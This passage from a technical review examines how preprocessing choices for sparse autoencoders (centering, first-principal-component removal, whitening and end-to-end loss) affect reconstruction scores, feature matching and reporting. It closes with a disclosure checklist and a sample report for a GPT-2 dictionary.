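The short passages in Delisle and Tan's experiments exaggerate the effect, because first tokens make up a larger share of the data. They measured this with a published SAE for Pythia-160M. PC1's share was 87.6% with 128-token passages, 66.6% with 512 tokens and 33.0% with 2,049. The ratio of content to total FVU fell from 8.1 to 1.5, almost entirely because total FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119. Content FVU stayed between 0.178 and 0.194, so it is easier to compare across passage lengths.

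Removing PC1 does not consistently raise the sharing rate over all features. The rate rose from 47.8% to 61.4% in Qwen but fell slightly in GPT-2 and all four Pythia models. Most of the disagreement between seeds has causes other than PC1.

Sparse probing barely improved either. The average accuracy of 20-feature classifiers across four tasks changed by less than one percentage point in each of eight models. This is unsurprising because PC1 contains little information about these tasks. Classifiers trained on GPT-2's full activations were right 80.0% of the time with or without PC1.

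Removing PC1 raised scores on an automated interpretability test for GPT-2 but lowered them for Llama-3.1-8B. In the test, one language model described each feature, and another used the description to predict where the feature would be active. Random guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-2's 100 most important features, the average rose from 0.47 to 0.73 with one pair of models and from 0.67 to 0.72 when the two models swapped roles. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 with either arrangement.

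In the vision model DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance, but removing it lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333. Sharing across the whole dictionary fell from 28.8% to 16.6%. A large PC1 share is therefore a reason to test removing PC1, but it does not guarantee that removal will help.

### Dense features

Researchers who remove a strong direction assume that a sparse dictionary should not represent it. Others disagree when the direction is a dense feature, meaning one that is active on a large share of tokens, often defined as more than 10%. Most of the tiles are not dense features. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, they are active almost exclusively on the start marker.

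Gao and colleagues warned that when $k$ is large, an SAE can reduce its error by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on most tokens, much as PCA would. In GPT-2 they found many dense features at $k = 512$, and these dictionaries seemed noticeably less interpretable.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that dense features are real features of the model rather than flaws in the SAE. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a new SAE, which had very few dense features. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of other features, the new SAE had dense features again.

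This experiment shows that dense features come from something in the activations, but not that the individual directions are meaningful. Tiles would pass the same test, because when Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from GPT-2's activations, the typical number of tiles fell from 65 to zero, even though which tiles appeared before the removal depended on the random seed.

Evidence about what dense features do is more persuasive. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that some track a token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Removing one pair of dense features changed how uncertain the model's predictions were. The change was much smaller when they held the factor RMSNorm divides by fixed, so the pair's direction seems to adjust the model's confidence by changing that factor. They explain fewer than half of the dense features and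 suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Coefficients cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can fall on either side of its reference point. In Gemma-2-2B, one such pair reconstructs most of PC1 across different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. Delisle and Tan also found two features closely aligned with PC1 in their own dictionary for this model.

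A researcher who removes PC1 can still study its coefficient separately as a single signed feature. In Pythia-1.4B, this coefficient has a correlation above 0.999 with the activation's norm, so it mostly indicates whether a token has massive activations. In a layer without massive activations, PC1 could instead represent position, topic or confidence, and removing it would leave the dictionary without a feature that the model uses.

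## Which preprocessing choices can be defended

Centering helped most in protein models, removing the first principal component helped most in Qwen-2.5-7B, and whitening helped most in the genomic model Evo1, so no single step is best for every model. A researcher choosing a step for a new model needs to decide which reconstruction errors matter. They can measure error in the activations' original units, weight every direction equally, or weight each direction by its effect on what the model computes.

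### Keeping the model's own units

The argument for only centering activations and scaling them all by one global factor is that the activations' original sizes affect the model's computation. Every sublayer adds its output to the same residual stream, so a longer output vector has more influence on what later sublayers receive.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose a test for claims of this kind. If two sets of weights compute the same function but give a quantity different values, the quantity is a property of the weights and not of the function. The ratio between two squared errors passes this test in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. Multiplying the stream by an arbitrary invertible matrix would change the norm by which each sublayer divides, so only rotations and rescaling by a global factor leave the function unchanged,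 and both preserve the ratio.

Squared error fails the test for queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much weight an attention head gives each token. The head uses only the inner product $q^\top k$, which stays the same if all queries are multiplied by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and all keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$. Suppose the two coordinates of a key have variances of 100 and 1. Dividing the first key coordinate by ten and multiplying the first query coordinate by ten leaves every inner product unchanged, but both key variances are now 1. An SAE trained on keys would favour the first coordinate in the original model and neither coordinate in the rescaled one. Yao and colleagues point out that a published method for discarding stored keys by cosine similarity could discard different tokens in two such versions. Rotary position embeddings, which many models use, restrict the choice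 of $\Lambda$ but still leave some freedom.

Using ordinary distances at the model's output also has some theoretical support. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows, in a simplified model of language, that gradient descent can make the directions for independent concepts nearly perpendicular, even though the training objective does not require it.

### Counting every direction equally

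The case for whitening is that variance can be a poor guide to what the model uses. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from layer 10 of GPT-2, where the first principal component (PC1) points almost exactly along the extreme activation of the first token. On all other tokens, the researchers replaced the PC1 part of the activation with the PC1 part from another text. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of only 0.01, the smallest change for any of the 30 leading components. A standard SAE still reproduced the PC1 part faithfully, and it had a cluster of 593 features pointing partly away from PC1. An SAE trained partly on the model's predictions had only two features in that cluster.

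This agrees with Delisle and Tan's finding that GPT-2's PC1 reflects little except position. That finding is a good reason to give PC1 less weight, but not to give all the other directions equal weight. Whitening assumes that an error of one standard deviation matters equally in every direction, which is also a substantive assumption.

Whitening gives the same dictionary problem in any linear coordinates, so it passes Yao and colleagues' test even for queries and keys. But it can discard real structure along with arbitrary units. For example, if a sample contains no more tokens than dimensions, and no token's activation is a linear combination of the others, whitening makes all the centered activations equally long and equally far apart, regardless of the model. Samples for SAE training are far larger than this.

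### Weighting errors by their effect on predictions

Two SAEs can have the same squared error and sparsity but differ in how useful their reconstructions are to a later layer. Suppose two tokens have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One SAE reconstructs them as $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Both use one feature per token and have the same total error, but the first SAE is better for a later layer that uses only the second coordinate and worse for one that uses only the first. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a general version of this result.

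Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE avoids squared error altogether. Researchers replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and compare the new predictions $\hat p$ with the original ones $p$. The loss is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p, p) + \phi\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

For small errors, this amounts to a new error metric. If an error $e = \hat x - x$ changes the logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities) by $Je$, the KL divergence for one prediction is approximately

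$$\tfrac12\,e^\top G\,e, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J.$$

This is half the variance of the logit changes, with each word weighted by its predicted probability. The metric $G$ differs from token to token, so no fixed preprocessing step can reproduce it. The KL term is the same for every set of weights that computes the same function, but the L1 penalty is not, because the decoder columns have length one in the original units.

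Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2, each starting with 46,080 features. The second in the table uses the loss above, and the third adds squared error at all later layers.

| Training loss | Active features per token | Live features | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

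The end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active features as the standard SAE for a similar effect on predictions. Part of this advantage is expected, because end-to-end training minimizes nearly the same quantity. However, the SAE trained on predictions alone reconstructed later layers' activations much worse, and its features differed widely between random seeds. In layer 10, its reconstructions at positions after the first token had on average 15% of the original length, compared with 91% for the standard SAE. GPT-2 can tolerate this because LayerNorm rescales its input, but later layers' additions then change the residual stream proportionally more, so the model may reach the same predictions through different computations.

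Adding the error at later layers largely solved these problems. The features became reproducible across seeds, and the later activations were about as accurate as with the standard SAE. But the added term measures squared error in the model's own units, so the method that worked best partly keeps those units and partly weights by effect. It was also two to three and a half times slower to train in its end-to-end form, and its features were no more interpretable than the standard SAE's at equal sparsity.

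*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* trains SAEs on squared error and adds KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which takes less compute than full end-to-end training. This fine-tuning closed 20% to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model with SAE reconstructions. On Gemma-2-2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active features, but not with 20. Several other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Much of an ordinary SAE's effect on predictions therefore seems to come from an easily corrected error, which weakens the case for training the whole dictionary differently.

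The KL and squared-error losses can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending partly on whether the activations are normalized. The fine-tuning recipe rescales the KL term in every batch to equal the squared error. This is convenient, but weighting the two equally is a convention, and the squared-error term still depends on preprocessing.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, take a metric from the model's weights instead of its activations. At the output, the model computes the probability of word $y$ from an activation $h$ and the word's unembedding vector $u_y$:

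$$P(y \mid h) \propto \exp(h^\top u_y).$$

Replacing every $u_y$ with $Au_y$ and every $h$ with $A^{-\top}h$ leaves these probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the angles between concepts.

Park and colleagues add a principle that does. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They require such concepts to be perpendicular, and assume that the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to the causal inner product

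$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top \operatorname{Cov}(u)^{-1}\,b$$

for directions in the space of unembedding vectors. Their derivation leaves one free number per dimension, which they set to one for lack of a principle for choosing it.

This whitens the unembedding vectors, not the activations. Activations transform in the opposite way, so the matching error metric for them is $\operatorname{Cov}(u)$. The quantity $e^\top\operatorname{Cov}(u)\,e$ is the variance of the logit changes with every word in the vocabulary weighted equally. For an error at the same point, the end-to-end loss also uses the variance of the logit changes, but weights each word by its predicted probability.

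The choice of weights can change which errors count most. Suppose the first coordinate of an unembedding vector represents language and the second represents gender, with "king" at $(3, 1)$, "queen" at $(3, -1)$, "roi" at $(-3, 1)$ and "reine" at $(-3, -1)$. With equal weights on the four words, an error in the language coordinate counts nine times as much as one in the gender coordinate. But if the text is clearly English and the model predicts "king" and "queen" with nearly equal probability, a small language error has almost no effect, and only the gender error matters.

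Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. Most pairs were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but related concepts, such as verb forms, were not. They also used this inner product to compute vectors to add to activations. The vector for gender raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king".

The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for the metric than they seem. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) used control concepts to repeat the analysis of a follow-up paper. Categories of random words also looked perpendicular, and so did joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Even random, untrained unembedding vectors gave the same result. Whitening spreads vectors apart, and random directions in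 a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular even without it. This matters for later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats inner products near zero as a sign that concepts are separable. The steering results are better support for the metric because they do not depend on the argument from perpendicularity.

None of these experiments trained an SAE with the causal inner product, and Park and colleagues did not apply it to intermediate layers. The causal inner product also weights all tokens equally, which is arbitrary because a rare word fragment counts as much as "the". End-to-end training replaces that choice with the choice of training text and of which output to measure. A direction that strongly changes predictions on one token in 10,000 has little influence on the average loss, so the training text determines which features are worth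 learning. Someone who cares about a rare but dangerous behaviour would need text that elicits it, or a different output to measure.

### Testing a preprocessing step

Any preprocessing step should at least give the same result when the model's weights change but the function it computes does not. The table shows whether the ideal dictionary of a TopK SAE trained on squared error meets this requirement after each preprocessing step.

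| Step | Unaffected by rotating or rescaling the residual stream | Unaffected by an invertible map of queries or keys |
|---|---|---|
| Centering and a global factor | yes | no |
| Division by each token's norm | yes | no |
| Division by each coordinate's standard deviation | no | no |
| Removal of PC1 | yes | no |
| Whitening with $\varepsilon = 0$ | yes | yes |
| Whitening with $\varepsilon$ a fraction of the largest variance | yes | no |

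The requirement rules out dividing each residual stream coordinate by its standard deviation, unless the researcher can show that the trained model's own axes matter. Several preprocessing steps satisfy it, so it cannot settle the choice alone. For keys, an alternative to whitening is to use the metric $\mathbb{E}[qq^\top]$, which measures the average squared error in the attention scores. A change of basis doesn't affect this error because queries and keys change in opposite ways.

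A preprocessing step that helps with one task may not help with another. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked the SAEs by interpretability and by how well their features steered the model's output. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) was 0.30, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 65% of pairs. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation fell to about zero. So the fact that a preprocessing step improves interpretability is little reason to use it for steering.

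**Recovery of known features.** Synthetic data can show whether a method finds directions that the researcher put there, but the result depends on how the data are built. Hindupur and colleagues show that different encoders suit different arrangements of concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold, suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and need the same number of features. Their own encoder, SpaDE, uses the distance from an activation to learned prototypes, so it suits concepts that are far apart.

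They tested these assumptions on clusters of points, with each cluster representing one concept. For a cluster near the origin that no flat boundary could separate from the rest, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features had $F_1$ scores of at most about 0.5, while SpaDE reached 1. In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a concept's variance only when $k$ exceeded that concept's number of dimensions. These clusters never overlap, whereas in superposition many features are active on the same token, so the tests do not show that SpaDE would be better for language models.

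Whitening can change which concepts differ clearly in angle or distance, but it cannot make a concept linearly separable that wasn't already, because it keeps flat boundaries flat. Centering can also change which concepts differ clearly in angle. For example, two clusters at $(3, 0)$ and $(9, 0)$ lie in the same direction from the origin, but in opposite directions after centering at $(6, 0)$.

Synthetic data with a large constant offset will favour centering, and synthetic data with as many sparse sources as dimensions will favour whitening. A fairer test would use synthetic activations that match the mean, variances and extreme tokens measured in the real model.

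**Stability.** Small changes to the preprocessing, such as a different $\varepsilon$, passage length or sample for the mean, should not change the features much. To test this, a researcher can train two dictionaries with the same preprocessing and different seeds, then two that also differ in preprocessing. After mapping all features to the original coordinates, the researcher can compare the fraction of features each pair shares. If the fractions are similar, the change in preprocessing had no detectable effect beyond that of changing the seed. Stable features are not necessarily relevant, as van den Berg and colleagues warned about metabolite rankings.

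Researchers should not judge a preprocessing step by a score that the step itself automatically changes. Removing PC1 and restoring it exactly leaves no error along PC1, so part of any fall in total FVU is guaranteed. For whitening, total FVU and content FVU can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did in Qwen. Prediction loss is a fair measure for both PC1 removal and whitening, but not for an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's predictions. Braun and colleagues' tests of later layers and random seeds were more informative because their predictions-only SAE was not trained to do well on them.

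### Choosing by purpose

In the next two tables, "experiment" means someone has tested the choice on real activations, and "argument" means the choice is supported by algebra or indirect evidence.

| Purpose | Defensible choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding concepts | Center the activations. | Experiment, in a protein model |
| | Try whitening, and select features by a measure that does not depend on scale. | Experiment for probing gains in two language models; argument for the selection rule |
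| Tracing circuits | Restore every component removed before training. | Experiment, on prediction loss |
| | Fine-tune briefly on squared error and KL divergence. | Experiment for prediction loss; argument for circuits |
| Steering | Leave PC1-aligned features out of importance rankings. | Experiment, on one grammatical task |
| | Choose features by their effect on the output, and add decoder columns in the original units. | Experiment for the selection; argument for the units |
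| Comparing layers | Use one global factor per layer, and compare content FVU. | Argument |
| Comparing models | Compare when features are active on the same text. | Argument |

When an SAE is used to trace circuits, whatever it fails to reconstruct appears in the circuit as an unexplained error term. Fine-tuning should make that term less important by reducing its effect on predictions, but none of these studies measured whether the resulting circuits were more accurate. A cosine between features from two models has no meaning without a map between their activation spaces, even if both spaces have the same number of dimensions. The same applies to two layers of one model, although their shared residual stream makes the identity map a more reasonable choice.

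### Choosing by diagnostic

A sample of activations is enough to compute four diagnostics before training anything.

| Diagnostic | Finding | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the mean, $\gamma$, after normalizing each token | well above 1 | Center before training. | Experiment, 454 layers |
| | mean much longer than the geometric median | Center on the geometric median. | Experiment, untrained SAEs |
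| Effective rank after centering | below about 2% of the dimension | Count dead features in an untrained SAE, and whiten at least partly if there are many. | Experiment, mainly one genomic model |
| PC1 share | above about 90% | Report content FVU, and rank features without the PC1-aligned ones. | Experiment, up to ten language models |
| | above 99% | Also compare training with PC1 removed and with whitening. | Experiment, one language model |
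| Spread of token norms | a few tokens above ten times the median | Keep them in training unless the finished SAE will always skip them. | Experiment, four language models |
| | similar norms on all tokens | Use a global factor instead of dividing by each norm. | Argument |

The thresholds are rough, and the diagnostics can seem to conflict. GPT-2 meets the threshold for whitening on PC1's share but not on effective rank, because the imbalance comes from the first position. It is simpler to leave that position out of the importance ranking. In Evo1, nearly every token has the imbalance, so leaving out a few tokens would not help and whitening is the better choice.

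## What published dictionaries disclose and what a report should contain

Anyone using a published dictionary has to repeat its preprocessing, and anyone comparing two has to know how their preprocessing differed. The papers describing the main public collections give only part of this information. Two of these collections are recent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers Google's second set of SAEs, for the Gemma 3 models, and *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) covers TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models.

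### What the papers state

| Dictionaries | Centering | Scaling | Loss computed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | learned bias, which the encoder subtracts | no factor in the equations | the encoder's input |
| Anthropic, 2024 | learned bias in the decoder only | one factor, for a mean squared norm of $d$ | scaled activations |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | each token's coordinate average, then a learned bias | division by each token's norm | normalized activations |
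| *Gemma Scope* | learned bias, which the encoder subtracts | one factor, for a mean squared norm of one | scaled activations |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | as in the first release | as in the first release | scaled activations |
| *Qwen-Scope* | not given with the training settings | not given with the training settings | not given with the training settings |

The collections also exclude different tokens. *Gemma Scope* excludes padding and the markers for the start and end of a text. McDougall and colleagues describe only what changed since that release, so readers must assume that the same exclusions apply to training, though they are stated for evaluation. Gao and colleagues mention no exclusions when they describe their inputs. They use 64-token passages, so one token in 64 is at a first position. *Qwen-Scope* drops activations with extremely large norms, which occur mostly at the first token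 in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, but gives no cutoff. Its training text is in-house data, so outsiders cannot recompute the missing statistics from the same text.

Folding the scaling factor into the weights makes a dictionary easier to use but hides the factor. *Gemma Scope* divides activations by a constant $C$ during training. Afterwards the researchers multiply the biases and thresholds by $C$ and leave the other weights alone, so the coefficients come out $C$ times as large, in the original units. A user needs $C$ to interpret the published penalty. These SAEs penalize the number of active features, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, and

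$$\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{C^2} + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_0 = \frac{1}{C^2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda C^2\lVert z\rVert_0\Big).$$

If $C$ is 100, the same $\lambda$ corresponds to a penalty of $10{,}000\lambda$ on the unscaled activations, or $100\lambda$ with an L1 penalty. A user can estimate $C$ from new activations, but only by using the same kind of text and excluding the same tokens.

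McDougall and colleagues train crosscoders on four layers at once and normalize each layer separately, so each crosscoder needs four factors. An error of length one in a layer with $C = 10$ then adds 100 times as much to the loss as the same error in a layer with $C = 100$. The team also fine-tunes SAEs on chat text for the instruction-tuned models, but does not say whether it recomputes the factor for that text.

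The exact point in the model where activations are taken also matters. *Gemma Scope* includes transcoders, dictionaries that predict a feed-forward network's output from its input. It takes this input just after RMSNorm, but first moves the RMSNorm gains into the weights that follow. Someone who loads the ordinary model would feed the transcoder activations that still include the gains, unintentionally rescaling every coordinate. The paper supplies code for loading the model correctly, which is more reliable than a description in words.

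### How much an omission can change a score

Delisle and Tan tested 50 SAEs from five collections on 128-token passages from WikiText-103. For each SAE, they computed the ratio of content FVU to total FVU, which is close to one when PC1 has little influence on the score.

| Collection | Tokens left out of the test | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope, for Llama-3.1-8B | start, end and padding | 1.02 |
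| OpenAI, GPT-2, in the normalized space | padding | 1.03 |
| *Gemma Scope* | start, end and padding | 1.05 |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | start, end and padding | 2.1 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | padding | 98.8 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, filtered | padding and norms above ten times the median | 1.03 |

The ratio for one OpenAI dictionary rises from 1.03 to 10.9 when measured in the original space. Both figures are correct, but a paper that gave either one without naming the space would mislead readers who assumed the other space. Llama Scope's low ratio probably depends on excluding the start marker, which accounts for most of PC1's dominance in Llama-3.1-8B. The medians also hide differences between layers. For example, Gemma Scope's ratio is 1.56 in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

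The missing cutoff in *Qwen-Scope* has larger consequences. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on SAEs for Qwen3-8B. The filtered rows below use the cutoff of 10 times the median.

| Layer | $k$ | Tokens | PC1's share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | all | 99.7% | 1.02 | 178 |
| 7 | 50 | filtered | 2.9% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 100 | all | 99.7% | 1.10 | 243 |
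| 7 | 100 | filtered | 2.9% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 18 | 50 | all | 99.1% | 0.23 | 20.8 |
| 18 | 50 | filtered | 2.5% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 50 | all | 75.0% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 50 | filtered | 8.0% | 0.28 | 0.31 |

At layer 7 with $k = 50$, the SAE does slightly worse than returning the mean when the test includes every token, but filtering out extreme tokens lowers its total FVU to 0.24. Training excluded these tokens, so the result on all tokens measures the SAE's performance outside its intended use. The SAE with 100 active features scores worse than the one with 50 on all tokens, but better after filtering.

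At layer 18, filtering instead raises total FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. The extreme tokens supply nearly all the variance in the denominator, and this SAE reconstructs them well enough, relative to their size, to lower its total score. Its content FVU on all tokens is 20.8, so the low total score hides poor content reconstruction.

The choice of cutoff makes no difference at layers 7 and 18, where cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 all remove the same 0.8% of tokens. That is close to one token in 128, as expected if the outliers are mostly first tokens. At layer 30, however, the cutoffs of 5 and 10 remove 0.8% of tokens and the cutoff of 20 removes practically none. Total FVU is 0.28 with the two lower cutoffs and 0.07 with the highest, so an unstated cutoff can change the reported error by a factor of almost four.

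### Comparing features across pipelines

The cosine between two features depends on the scale of each coordinate. The directions $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, so they count as a match under the usual threshold of 0.7. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 turns them into $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$, which are perpendicular. A matching threshold therefore can't be interpreted unless the report names the space in which it applies. Delisle and Tan state that they train their crosscoders on scaled activations but match features by "signed decoder cosine" in the original units.

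Mapping all features back to the original coordinates gives two pipelines a common space, but it can create matches that mean nothing. Suppose two people draw random directions in the whitened space and train nothing. Hardly any of these directions match there. Mapping them back multiplies each principal coordinate by its standard deviation. If PC1 holds 97% of the variance and the rest is spread over many directions, the squared cosine between a mapped direction and PC1 is about

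$$\frac{0.97\,g^2}{0.97\,g^2 + 0.03},$$

where $g$ has a standard normal distribution. Among several thousand mapped directions, some point almost exactly along PC1 and others almost exactly the opposite way. Any direction whose own cosine with PC1 exceeds 0.7 in absolute value will therefore find a match. That happens when $|g|$ exceeds 0.17, which is true of 86% of random directions. A sharing rate of 86% between two whitened dictionaries could thus be no better than chance.

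It helps to map random columns back in the same way and report their sharing rate as a baseline. It also helps to remove PC1 from both directions before computing the cosine. Delisle and Tan removed PC1 for the 50 most important features of standard GPT-2 SAEs, after matching each feature to its closest counterpart from another seed. The average cosine of what remained was 0.165, compared with 0.831 in SAEs with the added L1 penalty, so the better agreement in the latter was not confined to PC1.

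Comparing features by their coefficients avoids the choice of coordinates. If two features are active on the same tokens and their coefficients are highly correlated, they respond to the same thing in that text, whatever units their pipelines used. But the result depends on the text, and two features that represent opposite sides of the same distinction would be negatively correlated.

Sharing rates also depend on which features are counted. Delisle and Tan average over live features, which in their default SAEs are those active on more than about one token in 1,065. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead only if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would be live under Gao and colleagues' definition but left out of Delisle and Tan's average.

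### Reporting practice in other fields

Factor analysts have long faced the same problem. Standard advice is to report the type of matrix analyzed (covariance or correlation), the extraction method, and the rotation. The climate scientists' dispute over normalization showed that these details are not always enough.

*A Reporting Guideline for Observational Studies in Metabolomic Epidemiology* (Kelly, Reinke and colleagues, 2026) presents STROBE-MetEpi, a checklist of 31 items and subitems for studies that relate metabolites to human health. One item asks researchers who transform or scale their data before the analysis to describe their methods. The guideline does not recommend a method, because the best one depends on the data, the biological question and the statistical model. Kelly and colleagues argue that disclosure is vital because no method is standard, and this argument applies equally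 to sparse dictionaries.

Sixteen reviewers applied the checklist to 50 published papers to see whether it was needed, with at least three reviewers per paper. For the weakest items in the methods sections, which included data processing and cleaning, between 22.2% and 62.9% of ratings were good. These percentages are approximate because reviewers sometimes disagreed about the same paper.

The scaling item has two weaknesses that a checklist for dictionaries can avoid. First, it applies only if researchers scaled their data, so when a paper doesn't mention scaling, readers can't tell whether the researchers did none or forgot to report it. The guideline's item on missing data is stricter, because authors should state when no data were missing. Second, the scaling item doesn't require numbers. Kelly and colleagues quote, as an example of good reporting, a passage that names a software function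 that "truncates extreme outliers" but gives no cutoff. *Qwen-Scope* has the same omission.

Disclosure lets readers see what the researchers did, but not whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result. Sara Steegen and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with multiverse analysis, in which the analyst lists the reasonable options at each step of data processing, repeats the analysis for every combination, and reports all the results. When they applied it to a study that linked women's menstrual cycles to their religious and political attitudes, the statistical significance of the findings varied widely with arbitrary choices such as how to define the fertile days.

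A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of compute for SAEs. Three ways of centering, three of scaling and two rules for excluding tokens give 18 pipelines, and two seeds for each make 36 training runs. That may be feasible for small dictionaries on one layer. A multiverse analysis also makes method mining harder, because the researcher publishes all the results instead of only the most attractive one.

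### A checklist

Each row needs an entry, and "none" is a valid one.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Activations | model version, layer and numbering scheme, position relative to any normalization, gains moved into other weights |
| Text | corpus, number of tokens, passage length, use of a start marker |
| Excluded tokens | rule, numerical cutoff and share removed, separately for training, ranking and evaluation |
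| Center | mean, geometric median or learned bias, with the sample used and the bias's starting value |
| Scale | formula and numerical factors |
| Whitening or removed directions | method, $\varepsilon$, number of directions, sample used for the covariance |
| Order | sequence of the steps above |
| Loss | space of the reconstruction error and of any sparsity penalty |
| Decoder columns | space in which they have length one, in training and in the released weights |
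| Diagnostics | PC1's share of the variance, and $\gamma$ if the pipeline does not center |
| Error | total and content FVU with their space, and prediction loss with and without reconstructions |
| Matching | space, threshold, signed or absolute cosine, definition of a live feature, seeds compared, random baseline |
| Second pipeline | result of the sensitivity test below |

A file with the mean, the scaling factors and any whitening matrix would specify several of these rows more precisely than prose, and users could check their own preprocessing against it.

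A report should give prediction loss in its own units, not only as a percentage. Scores measured against zeroed activations, such as SAEBench's loss score, can be high even for a poor SAE, because zeroing the activations harms prediction so much. Gao and colleagues' largest dictionary scores 98.2% on such a measure, yet inserting it into GPT-4 raises the prediction loss to a level that a model could reach with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

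### A minimal sensitivity test

The stability comparison outlined earlier needs only four training runs for two pipelines, A and B.

1. Choose B before looking at any features. It should be a pipeline that the researcher could have defended as the main one.
2. Train two dictionaries with each pipeline, using different seeds but the same tokens, width and number of active features. With an L1 penalty, this means retuning $\lambda$ for B.
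3. Map all decoder columns back to the original coordinates and rescale them to length one. If either pipeline weakens or removes PC1, also compare the columns with PC1 removed.
4. Compute the sharing rate within A, within B, and between A and B. For the last, average over all four pairs of dictionaries, in both directions.
5. Subtract the rate between pipelines from the average of the two rates within them:

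$$\Delta = \frac{S_{AA} + S_{BB}}{2} - S_{AB}.$$

Suppose the rates within the pipelines are 60% and 56%. If the rate between them is 57%, $\Delta$ is one percentage point, and changing the pipeline matters little more than changing the seed. If it is 35%, $\Delta$ is 23 points, and the preprocessing has a large effect beyond that of the seed. Four runs are too few to estimate how much $\Delta$ varies, so a small difference should be checked with more seeds. Delisle and Tan usually use five seeds, which gives 20 comparisons within a pipeline when each pair counts in both directions.

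An average over a whole dictionary can hide changes in the features that support a study's conclusions, so a researcher should repeat the calculation for those features. If one of them has no match in the second dictionary from pipeline A, it depends on the seed, and the test provides no evidence about preprocessing. If it appears in both of A's dictionaries but in neither of B's, the conclusion holds only under A's preprocessing, and the report should say so.

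### A sample report

The following entries describe Delisle and Tan's standard SAE for GPT-2, with PC1 removal as the second pipeline.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activations | GPT-2, layer 6 of 12 counting from 0, residual stream before the next layer's normalization |
| Text | 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, passages of at most 128 tokens, default special tokens |
| Excluded tokens | padding only |
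| Center | mean of the 5 million activations, plus a learned bias that starts at zero |
| Scale | none |
| Whitening or removed directions | none |
| Order | centering only |
| Loss | squared error in the original units, no sparsity penalty, $k = 64$ of 3,072 features |
| Decoder columns | length one in the original units |
| Diagnostics | PC1's share 96.7%, or 3.9% without the first position |
| Error | total FVU 0.0043 and content FVU 0.137 in the original units; prediction loss 4.114 with reconstructions, and 3.93 for the original model in a separate test |
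| Matching | signed cosine of at least 0.7 in the original units, live features only, five seeds; 46.6% shared overall and 5.5% among the top 50; random baseline to be added |
| Second pipeline | content FVU 0.133, prediction loss 4.114, 73.0% shared among the top 50; sharing between the pipelines to be added |

The choice between the two pipelines determines whether another training run would find most of the top 50 features again. A report limited to reconstruction would make this choice look unimportant, because the pipelines have the same prediction loss and almost the same content FVU. The missing rate between pipelines would show how much the rest of the dictionary depends on the choice. If that rate were close to 47%, removing PC1 would change the dictionary as a whole about as much as changing the seed does.
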